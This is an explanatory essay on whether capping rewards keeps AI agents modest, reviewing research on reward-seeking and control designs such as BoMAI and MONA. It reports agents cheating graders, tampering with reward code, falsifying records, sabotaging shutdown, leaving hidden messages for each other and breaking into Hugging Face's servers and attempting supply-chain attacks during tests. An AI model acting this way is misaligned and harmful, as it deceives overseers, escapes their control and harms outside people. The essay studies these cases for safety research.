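Cohen replies in the Hear This Idea interview that an agent that isn't trying to get far more reward than any person could is unlikely to do so. His example is an agent that is repeatedly put into unfamiliar video games during training. It has to find out what counts as success in each game, so it must treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence about its goal. It then has reason to interfere with that observation, unless it has the large built-in bias that his argument about tampering assumes it lacks.

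Cohen also thinks evolution is a poor comparison. Evolution is slow, selects only on what happens in real lives, and has had no time to adapt people to sperm banks. A training program can use a model of the world to simulate situations in which an old habit stops earning reward, and correct the agent before it encounters them.

Other critics focus on mistakes in the rewards. As Turner says, training would favour neither motive if clean rooms and good ratings always went together, but owners make mistakes. Suppose a robot that wants clean rooms averages 0.95, while one that wants good ratings cleans equally well, hides whatever it can't clean, and averages 0.97. Training then favours wanting ratings by 0.02 an evening. With an owner who is hard to please but easy to fool, the averages might be 0.4 and 0.6, and the advantage would be ten times as large.

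This counts somewhat in favor of modest rewards, and the threshold calculation left it out. When honest work already earns nearly the maximum, the robot would get little extra reward from studying its judge, so training does little to encourage it. This advantage, too, depends on the owner being satisfied.

A narrow task may also help. According to a comment on *Physics of RL toy scaling laws for the emergence of reward*, training on diverse environments might favour generally useful patterns of thought, such as seeking reward, if what the agent learns in one environment carries over to the others. Working out what the judge wants helps with both cleaning and writing a sonnet, while looking for dust helps only with cleaning. Turner had also noticed this possibility, but he pointed out that broad training strengthens the rewarded activities themselves too. A robot trained only to clean would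 be pushed less towards seeking reward than a general assistant sold as a cleaner.

*When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer gwern disagreed with Turner, arguing that reward is the optimization target for a broad range of learning algorithms. Even a simple training method can produce a network that plans internally, and the network may plan how to get reward.

Language models raise a further difficulty because they have read about reward before their reinforcement learning starts, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward from the beginning. Turner's rubbish robot, by contrast, has to learn about rubbish long before it can understand a reward button. Turner acknowledged in his 2022 essay that he hadn't analysed the case of language models. He has since said that he considers direct reward-seeking more likely, although he still doesn't expect ordinary training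 to produce it spontaneously.

Turner's critics are right that training can make an agent want reward, even though, as he points out, this doesn't follow from the definition of reinforcement learning. It is especially likely when the agent already understands reward and its judge makes mistakes it can exploit.

### Why the objection also weakens the defence

If Turner is right, we should be less confident that a clever robot will seize the memory cell that stores its rating. But we should also be less confident that a cap on its ratings will keep it modest. If the robot doesn't care about the number in its memory, we can't count on it to stop when that number reaches 1.

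A robot that doesn't want reward may still seek power over the reward channel. In a footnote to *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner quotes his colleague Quintin Pope, who thinks an AI would probably want to control the reward button so that people couldn't update its values in ways it wouldn't endorse. The household robot that wants as many clean rooms as possible might block its owner's ratings because they could train that desire away.

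An uncapped reward can also produce a modest goal. The trading program earns a point per dollar without limit, but training could leave it with sensible trading habits and no desire for money. A limit on the reward is therefore neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for a modest goal. Training has to produce a modest goal, and the designers have to check that it did.

### Cotra's story of approval and takeover

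Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022) describes how training on human approval could end in takeover. In its scenario, a company called Magma trains a single model, Alex, on a wide range of difficult tasks, using human feedback and other measures of performance. Cotra assumes that companies race to build the most powerful models they can, that this kind of training is enough to produce a model able to transform science, and that companies take only the most basic precautions against takeover. If all three assumptions hold, she thinks takeover is more likely than not.

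The story runs as follows:

1. Magma trains Alex to be competent and to behave in ways that human judges consider safe.
2. Alex becomes good at making creative plans for long-term, open-ended goals, which Magma actively encourages.
3. Alex comes to understand that it is a machine-learning model, how its training works and how its judges think.
4. The judges make systematic mistakes, so Alex earns the most reward by appearing safe at all times and deceiving them when deception pays.
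5. Magma puts many copies of Alex to work on research. Humans lose track of what the copies are doing, and seizing control becomes the best way for Alex to secure its rewards or to achieve almost anything else it might want.

If people notice an early attempt and stop it, Cotra expects Magma to respond in the easiest way, by giving Alex a large negative reward for trying. She thinks this would probably make Alex more patient and calculating, and that researchers would see fewer warning signs afterwards.

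This step depends on how the lesson generalises. Suppose the household robot tries to reach its memory cell on a hundred evenings, and the owner catches and punishes it on the fifty when she is at home. The adjustment formula makes the attempt less likely in situations like those fifty evenings and more likely in situations like the other fifty, when it succeeds. If the robot's network responds differently to the two kinds of evening, the robot will learn to wait until she goes out. If the network barely distinguishes them, a heavy enough punishment could suppress the attempts altogether. Cotra expects a model as perceptive as Alex to distinguish them, and that seems the better guess.

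Redwood Research adds a reason to worry about punishing the behavior developers catch. It expects people to notice agents that want reward in the episode. One way is through "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer an AI control of its own training inside a sealed environment and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. An agent that cares only about current reward should accept if it believes the offer. But if developers train against that response, they may be left with an agent that no longer believes them, or with an influence-seeker or a schemer that would have refused from the start.

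Alex's job is much broader than cleaning one house. Magma wants open-ended plans that change the world, so the approval Alex earns is modest only in that a person gives it. Cotra describes the scenario as simplified and very unlikely to happen exactly this way. If Alex wants reward, its motive for takeover comes largely from the prospect of forcing its rewards to stay high indefinitely. A cap combined with a definite end date would remove that prospect. These limits do nothing if Alex wants something else, and Cotra intends her last step to apply to other motives too.

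### Whether cheating on small tasks spreads

Cheating on a modest task may do little damage in itself, as when a cleaning robot sweeps dirt under the rug. Two studies from 2025 tested whether a language model that learns to cheat on its tasks also starts to misbehave in other ways.

In *School of Reward Hacks*, Mia Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) several models on more than a thousand examples of cheating on short, low-stakes tasks, such as writing poems and simple programs. The models then cheated on new kinds of task and chose less knowledgeable judges when they could. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, also wrote fantasies about setting up a dictatorship and tried to avoid shutdown, although the examples contained nothing of the sort.

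These models learned by copying examples rather than by earning reward. Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025) studied training closer to ordinary practice. The researchers took a model that had only learned to predict text, gave it information about ways to cheat, and trained it with reinforcement learning on programming tasks that Anthropic had used in real training. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to cooperate with malicious users and reason about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to work on the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs. In about half of its answers to a simple question about its goals, it reasoned about how to appear well-behaved while concealing other aims.

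After ordinary safety training on conversations, the model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable worked better, reducing the wider misconduct by 75–90%, although the model still cheated on nearly every task.

That last result bears directly on the first premise, because someone who looked only at the reward would have predicted the same motives in both versions. The rewards and the cheating were almost the same, yet the models turned out very different, apparently because cheating meant something different in each version. A model that cheats against its instructions may be learning that it is the sort of AI that does forbidden things.

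The Anthropic researchers chose tasks on which cheating was possible and taught the model how to do it, so their percentages don't show how often this happens in normal training. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) offers a partial comparison, because it ran some of the same tests on copies of the reasoning model o3 saved during training, before any safety training. It found no misconduct and no sign of the villainous personality that earlier research had found in models trained on bad examples. But successful cheating had also remained very rare during this part of o3's training. The result is therefore compatible with Anthropic's, since it doesn't test whether learning to cheat leads to other misconduct.

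### How often models think about being scored

In the same research, OpenAI measured how often o3 reasoned about rewards, graders or oversight outside the task's scenario, which it calls metagaming. Metagaming became more common during reinforcement learning, even on tasks where the model's reasoning did not get longer. A narrower measure, how often o3 said during alignment tests that it was probably in one, rose from 2% to 20.6%.

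Safety training had mixed effects. The table compares the last copy saved before safety training with the released model on three tests.

| Test | Reasoning about graders or oversight | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting that a programming task is impossible | 62.1% → 58.3% | Not given |
| Answering questions when a high score would block the model's release | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
| Recording readings above a legal limit, under pressure to falsify them | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |

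The falsification test looks like a success, but OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model became more honest or stopped writing down its reasoning about graders. Such reasoning is much rarer in real use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled conversations with OpenAI's coding tool and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT turns, though the two rates came from different models.

Thinking about a grader is not the same as obeying one. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore tested whether a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learned that graders reward a particular programming style while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite style. The other copy learned the reverse. The researchers then calculated:

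grader gap = (how often the first copy uses the style) − (how often the second copy uses it)

If the first copy used the style in 90% of its programs and the second in 10%, the gap would be 80 points, indicating a strong tendency to follow the grader. A model that always followed the other authority would have a gap of −100 points.

In copies of o3 saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, again without safety training, the gap tended to grow as training went on. It stayed small when neither authority was a grader. Honesty followed a similar pattern. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed for its task. Its beliefs about what graders rewarded affected whether it kept the promise much more in the later copy than in the earlier one. To check the method, the researchers measured a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research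 had trained to cheat. Its average gap on one programming style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A version of another model, Kimi K2.5, that had learned to cheat less thoroughly changed much less.

According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic reported that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes.

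These findings count against the strongest reading of Turner's argument, because reinforcement learning did make a model more responsive to what it thought graders wanted. For example, when o3 was asked for a random odd number, it noticed a stray note suggesting that a grader rewarded even numbers, and answered 4. But Turner's own standard is whether a model reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward, and following a grader's preferred programming style falls well short of that.

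The results also don't show why the models side with graders. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values the grader's approval for its own sake or uses it to protect some other goal. A cap on reward would limit only the first motive. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes reasoning so full of guesses about what the developers want the model to think that it could be interpreted in almost any way.

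## What AI agents given small tasks have done

A model that answers 4 to satisfy its grader when someone wants an odd number harms nobody, but the same behaviour matters more once the model can run programs, use the internet and change files. Since 2024, researchers have watched such agents work on short, narrow tasks, the kind on which the household robot's defenders would expect good behaviour. Most runs end with nothing worse than a wrong answer. But some agents have rewritten their own scores or disabled the program that was about to shut them down, and in July 2026 hundreds of agents broke into another company's servers while trying to pass a test.

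### Experiments in 2024 and 2025

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model that learns minor dishonesty will later tamper with its own reward. They trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious kinds of gaming. At first it could earn reward by agreeing with a user's political views, and later by altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. The last task, which they kept out of training, gave the model access to a copy of the program that calculated its reward. The model rewrote the program in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in 7 of those it also altered the tests that would have exposed the change. A model without this training never rewrote the program in 100,000 trials.

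The next year, Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, told models to win a chess game against Stockfish, a program no human can beat. The models had access to the computer that ran the game. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1 cheated without any hint from the researchers, for example by changing the recorded position of the pieces. According to news reports of the study, o1-preview tried to cheat 37% of the time and R1 11%. Older models such as GPT-4o cheated only after the researchers told them normal play wouldn't work.

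Omohundro's chess robot was dangerous because it always had another game to win. These models cheated even though winning a single game would have completed their task, but they had almost no chance of winning that game honestly.

Palisade also tested whether models would let someone shut them down during a short task. While the models worked through a few simple mathematics problems, they received a warning that the computer would soon turn off. The researchers had instructed them to allow this. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown program in 7 of 100 runs, its codex-mini in 12 and its o4-mini in 1. All three did so more often when the researchers left out the instruction to allow shutdown.

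Many readers took this as evidence of a survival instinct, but Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind argued in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) that the models had conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and no way of knowing which mattered more. When they added that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, every model they tested, including o3, complied every time. Palisade then tested more models in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025) and reported sabotage rates as high as 97% in some conditions, despite explicit instructions not to interfere. The rates depended on how clearly the prompt gave the instruction and whether its wording suggested that the model's survival was at stake.

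Either reading somewhat weakens the case for modest rewards. A model with no interest in survival can still disable a shutdown program so that it can finish its math problems, much as Russell's robot disables a human so that it can fetch coffee. Rajamanoharan and Nanda's result is encouraging for a different reason. In the models they tested, one clear sentence was enough to outweigh this incentive.

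### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent has to use one particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards against hacking to find out what the models could do. It meant each agent to be cut off from the internet and from the other agents.

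Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research later examined the agents' records at OpenAI's offices. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

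According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories between 11 and 13 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were probably responsible.

Many of these agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without exploiting the program. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded from it that the scorer would check the record of their work and fail any agent that had obtained the flag in the wrong way.

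They therefore spent days trying to find out how the scorer worked and how to make a false solution look genuine. They hoped that Hugging Face's servers would hold records of other ExploitGym runs, which might contain clues. But OpenAI had not set up any such check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it already had.

Wijk and colleagues used an AI system to classify the reasons that 100 agents gave in their written reasoning as they joined the attack. These agents all joined during the hour when the most new agents did, and each could have several reasons.

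| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60% of them mainly wanted to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30% mainly wanted to find solutions or records. The investigators say these two motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might want the records because they could show how the scorer worked. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account of the attack, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

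The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and in the sample the investigators checked, none concluded that it was part of the task. One wrote "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue" and decided to carry on. Another refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. A third kept using stolen login details but chose not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. The investigators found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

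Some agents also falsified entries in the records of their own work. The investigators found such entries in about 7% of the records they examined, and all of them looked like small tests of the technique. The agents' reasoning showed that they wanted to deceive the automated scorer. The investigators found only rare and weak signs that agents wanted to hide anything from people.

These findings have unusual limits. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 records, most of them extremely long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators warn that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators say it removed nothing important beyond the omissions they marked. One reader, commenting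 on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, criticised OpenAI for demanding such restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation.

### Why a limit of one pass did not help

The ExploitGym agents are more like the household robot than the chess robot. Each had a narrow task, a fixed budget and nothing more to gain after a single pass. By the defenders' reasoning, such an agent has little reason to attack anyone.

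But the defenders also assume that ordinary good work earns nearly all the available reward. Suppose an agent cares only about passing, has an 80% chance of passing honestly, and would certainly fail if a cheat went wrong. Cheating is then worthwhile only if it is more than 80% likely to work. If the task is impossible, the agent has no chance of passing honestly, so C, the value of cooperating, is 0. If a failed cheat leads only to the same fail, F is 0 too. The threshold is then zero, and any cheat with some chance of working is worth trying, however small the prize.

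OpenAI's figures fit this calculation well. Of the 898 tasks, there are 198 (22%) that no model has ever solved, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Some of this difference may arise simply because an agent that can't finish keeps working and has more time to come across the board. OpenAI did find that agents were more likely to take part when it let them reason for longer.

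Some agents made this kind of calculation explicitly. One had prepared an experiment that might have revealed more about the scorer. It estimated that the experiment could help in less than 5% of cases and had perhaps a 20% risk of spoiling the agent's own result, so it removed the experiment minutes before submitting its work.

The household robot would face a similar situation if its owner gave it a 0 every evening until it removed a wine stain that no product could get out. It would have a reason to put a rug over the stain or forge the rating. But if she went back to her usual standards the following week, the robot would also have a reason for caution, because it would have later ratings to protect. An ExploitGym agent had no later tasks to lose. Giving a task a definite end removes the reward for slow plans, but it also removes this reason for caution.

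The calculation doesn't explain everything the agents did. Many shared discoveries that couldn't help with their own tasks, and some risked or gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the others. Several believed they had already disqualified themselves by seeing the flag and so had little to lose. One of them, with a large budget left, concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." But an agent that cared only about its own pass would have had no reason to run experiments for the others, even if it had nothing to lose.

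OpenAI had trained the research model to work with other agents, and thinks this training carried over to channels OpenAI had never approved. If an agent cares whether its peers pass, the limit of one pass per agent no longer restricts what it can gain, so a general method of fooling the scorer would be worth hundreds of passes to it.

It is also unclear whether the agents wanted reward at all. ExploitGym was a test, so passing it would not have trained them as a reward would. They may have wanted a passing score for its own sake, or may simply have learned to keep looking for one. Turner's standard for reward-seeking involves a choice between the reward and the task. Agents given impossible tasks could not choose the task, so their behavior could not show whether they met that standard.

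### How training had rewarded similar behaviour

OpenAI reviewed the training of the models involved and found that it had rewarded them for going outside the bounds of much smaller tasks. In one case, an agent had to publish a post showing a particular update time on a practice copy of a social media site. The page had no way to set the time, so the agent searched its environment, gained full administrative control of the machine it was working on, and changed the time from there. It received a positive reward.

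Another agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it exactly and was rewarded too. These rewards strengthened the agents' habit of breaking into places they weren't supposed to access, and capping the size of the rewards would not have prevented that.

OpenAI's review found that cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident. In one run, attempts to probe systems outside the task also became more common. The company says it has fixed the vast majority of the cheats it has seen, but that some get through as tasks become more complex. It adds that developers often want an agent to find shortcuts, which makes it hard to decide which ones to penalise.

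The habit of leaving messages also began with a small task. In May 2026, an agent in training was given a spreadsheet task that referred to files on the internet, which it couldn't reach. While trying to break through the restriction, it left a file in a shared system. A few days later, an agent that needed a missing protein database left a note there asking any other agent to upload it. Other agents found such notes and began to write their own.

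OpenAI describes the July attack as an outlier that required a combination of impossible tasks, models that kept working on them for a very long time, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their goal. That seems a fair description of the attack's scale, but the individual conditions are much less unusual. Any agent that does enough work will eventually run into a broken link or a missing file, and developers are trying to make agents more persistent.

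### Cheating in other tests

A few weeks before the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating had made its capabilities difficult to measure. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

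METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, but with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

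The range reflects how often the model cheated on tasks that mattered for the estimate, but it reveals little about why. METR notes that the wording of the tasks and the surrounding instructions can affect how often a model cheats. It found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was easy to see and that OpenAI had noticed and reported other cases inside the company, because worse tendencies would then probably have come to light too. METR would worry more if a later model seemed much better behaved, because that model might only have learned to avoid detection.

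The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has looked for the same behaviour in its cybersecurity tests. Agents had to find flags in simulated computer systems, with clear rules and an intended route to the answer. AISI counted an agent as cheating when it tried to reach the goal through an out-of-scope or explicitly forbidden action. All five models it tested cheated at least sometimes. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, and Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives 12.6% of runs for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

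When AISI asked the models about the cheating afterwards, they often failed to admit it, and in less than half of cases did they describe it as wrong. They often hadn't mentioned it in their reasoning either. The agents that attacked Hugging Face discussed their plans at length, but AISI's results suggest that developers can't rely on a model's reasoning to reveal a cheat in advance.

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI tested seven models in 122 runs on two simulated networks and gave them access to the internet. Its technical paper, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, reports 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some of which targeted real people and organisations. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* says that Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for most of these actions, which occurred in 10 of the runs.

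In the most serious case, Mythos 5 was assigned only to find a flag in a simulated network. It chose to attempt a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software that the target relies on. It created an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and approached the maintainer of a real open-source project. AISI knows of no resulting harm, and it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people.

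### How far the test conditions explain it

None of these agents tried to gain lasting control over people. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did gather login details and administrative access, and OpenAI later removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created on its own systems. This supports the weak form of instrumental convergence, since even a task as small as finding one flag gave agents a use for more access. But the recorded reasons for the attack concerned the test. Activity fell sharply on 12 July, after many runs had ended at once and the attack had produced little that helped with the scorer. Some of the remaining agents were still trying to use their stolen access when Hugging Face cut it off the next day.

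OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents. Even if there were only 20,000, the 1,200 on the message board were 6% of them. Some of the others may also have broken the rules, since OpenAI found agents looking for solutions online as well. But agents that knew about the attack usually joined it. Of the 533 that had been using the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon took part.

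Testers also create conditions that a normal user would not. They switch off safeguards, ask for hacking and let agents run for days. In an earlier study by Anthropic, models resorted to blackmail to avoid replacement. Lynch, one of the researchers, says in Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* that the team kept removing harmless options until the harmful one looked best, although the model could always have accepted its replacement. ExploitGym's impossible tasks had much the same effect, though nobody designed them to provoke misconduct, and its agents could also have given up and accepted a fail.

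Unclear instructions may have contributed to AISI's incident. OpenAI reports that AISI's prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. The Hugging Face attack is harder to attribute to unclear instructions, because the ExploitGym instructions limited each agent to one specified flaw and the agents discussed that rule at length.

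After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how often agents working on ExploitGym break into systems outside their task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the agents used the software and standing instructions that OpenAI gives its customers, which tell a model to stay within bounds. The task and the reward for passing were the same in both conditions, so something other than the size of the reward must have restrained the agents. The result therefore doesn't support the argument that a modest reward keeps an agent safe.

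The investigators treated the episode as more than a quirk of testing. One of them, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called it "a major warning shot".

### Newer models

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol, in September 2026. OpenAI says Astra is better at staying within its authorised scope, and cites a simulation that used more than 54,000 internal tasks.

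Later that month, AISI reported that Astra carries out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models do. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* adds that OpenAI's documentation of Astra describes external tests in which the model created fake identities and sometimes asked for permission, then continued without human approval.

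OpenAI's claim and AISI's finding could both be true, because OpenAI's simulation used the company's internal tasks, while AISI was looking for one particular kind of attack. Socket notes that Astra is also much better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol, so part of the increase may reflect greater skill. Whatever the cause, Astra's attacks would harm the people whose software it targeted outside a simulation.

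## Limits on how far ahead the agent looks

The agents that attacked Hugging Face spent days studying their scorer because they hoped it would help them pass the test later. An agent that cared only about the reward for its next action would have had no reason to start. Most plans for gaining control also require an agent to give up reward now to get it later. A limit on how far ahead an agent looks may therefore do more to prevent takeover than a limit on how much reward it can get.

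Suppose the robot whose owner approves on only 40% of days has two days of service left. It can clean on both days, or it can spend the first day breaking into her phone, which leaves the house dirty and earns no reward, and send itself a perfect rating on the second.

| Plan | First evening | Second evening | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean on both days | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Break into the phone, then forge a rating | 0 | 1 | 1 |

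A robot that counts both evenings' ratings will break into the phone. A robot that counts only tonight's rating will clean, because cleaning earns 0.4 tonight and starting the break-in earns 0. It may know exactly what the break-in would earn tomorrow, but it doesn't count tomorrow's rating. It would make the same choice every morning, however many days of service it had left, and so never start the break-in. Researchers call such an agent myopic.

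Discounting later rewards is a weaker safeguard than ignoring them. With a discount factor of γ, the break-in is worth γ and cleaning is worth 0.4 + 0.4γ, so the robot prefers the break-in if γ is above two thirds. If ratings had no cap and a forged one could be worth a million points, even a robot with γ at 0.01 would value the break-in at 10,000 points. With γ at 0, it would still clean, however large the forged rating. But a myopic robot would forge a rating if it could break into the phone and use it on the same day.

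The paperclip factory's time limit and the robot's planned shutdown both depended on the agent ignoring later reward. Two designs try to make an agent do this, one with a locked door and the other by changing how the agent is trained.

### An agent in a sealed room

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter describe an agent called BoMAI, short for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator and has no connection to the outside world. BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. An episode is a fixed number of these exchanges. If someone presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and BoMAI gets 0 for every remaining exchange.

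BoMAI counts only the current episode's reward, which is fixed by the time the door opens, so power over the outside world is useless to it. It also has an incentive to keep the door shut, because if it earns 0.95 per exchange and the operator leaves after 5 of 20 exchanges, it loses about 14 points.

This reasoning concerns what would actually help BoMAI, but BoMAI has to learn how the world works and acts on what it believes would help. It considers an enormous collection of programs that each predict the observations and rewards that will follow BoMAI's actions. It adjusts the programs' probabilities as evidence comes in, and plans each episode with the most probable one. A human mentor chooses the actions in some episodes, mostly when BoMAI expects to learn a lot from the mentor, and these episodes become rarer over time.

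Some of these programs are dangerously wrong. In one, the reward is whatever the computer's memory ends up holding, rather than what the operator typed. If BoMAI planned with that program, it might trick the operator into starting something outside that later altered the memory. BoMAI's experience fits this program as well as it fits the correct one, as in Cohen's later argument about reward tampering.

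Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter penalise memory use to disfavour programs whose predicted rewards depend on what happens outside during an episode. Such a program has to simulate those outside events before the episode ends, which should take extra memory. A program that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens can leave that work until afterwards. Each program starts with a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where ℓ is the number of memory cells it can use during an episode and β is a number between 0 and 1. Ten extra cells reduce a program's starting weight about a thousandfold if β is 0.5, and ten-billionfold if β is 0.1.

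The authors call a program benign if the rewards it predicts don't depend on outside events caused by BoMAI's actions in the same episode. Their main safety theorem is:

lim(β→0) P(after some episode i₀, BoMAI always plans with a benign program) = 1

Designers can bring the probability that BoMAI eventually loses all outside ambitions as close to 1 as they like by making the memory penalty severe enough. Another theorem shows that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as its human mentor would, so its lack of ambition isn't due to incompetence.

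The safety result depends on these assumptions:

1. The true workings of the world are among the programs BoMAI considers.
2. Any sufficiently accurate program that isn't benign needs more memory during an episode than the true one does.
3. No information leaves the room while the door is shut, and nobody has tampered with the computer.

The first assumption makes BoMAI impossible to run, because BoMAI would have to simulate the whole world alongside many alternatives. The paper offers BoMAI as a theoretical model for practical designs to imitate. For the second assumption, the paper examines a public leaderboard of learning agents and finds that, among those with above-median scores, memory use increased with the size of the environment. This supports the idea that larger systems take more memory to model, but it is far from showing that every dangerous program needs more memory than the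 true one.

"Asymptotically" in the title means that the guarantee applies only in the long run. The theorem gives no way to calculate i₀, which could be the tenth episode or the ten-millionth, and until then BoMAI may plan with a program that gives it reasons to influence the outside world. For this period, the paper has only an informal argument for expecting BoMAI to learn very early that an open door means no more reward, especially if the mentor demonstrates it. Because BoMAI never sees the outside world directly, it should learn this long before it knows enough to form elaborate plans involving that world. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, the 2021 version, still relies on this argument.

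The argument is plausible for an agent that starts with no knowledge. It is much weaker for a language model, which was trained on text about banks, governments and computer networks before its first episode and so could plan in detail before learning anything about the door.

The operator is another weakness, because they eventually leave the room. BoMAI has an incentive to give convincing answers, which may not be correct. "Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence" suggests asking it in the next episode for the best argument against its earlier proposal, so that operators gradually become better judges. BoMAI might also threaten to cause damage outside the room unless the operator gives it a high reward. The paper doesn't consider this extremely dangerous, because BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving.

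That reply works if the operator recognises the threat, but it doesn't cover bad advice that the operator follows in good faith. BoMAI would have no reason to cause or avoid the resulting harm.

### Approving each step before its results are known

A household robot can't do its job from inside a sealed room. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method that doesn't need one. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and the team developed it at Google DeepMind. Instead of training an agent to maximise its return, MONA trains it to choose the action a in situation s that maximises:

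rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can therefore learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer in advance.

Suppose the robot has to move the furniture today so that it can shampoo the carpets tomorrow. If it maximized only tonight's rating of the house, it would never move the furniture. Under MONA, its owner can approve the move because she sees its purpose. She wouldn't approve of the robot spending a day breaking into her phone, even if that led to better ratings later. A careful owner also wouldn't approve leaving the furniture in the hall for a second day, since that improves nothing. This avoids the permanently cluttered hall that mistaken ratings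 produced in the deep-cleaning example.

Farquhar and colleagues distinguish single-step reward hacking from multi-step reward hacking, which requires at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. They use a causal influence diagram to prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later situations or later rewards. The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval for its present action, for example by misleading the overseer about what that action will lead to.

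MONA was tested in three small settings. In each, ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards and differed only in how far back they carried later rewards.

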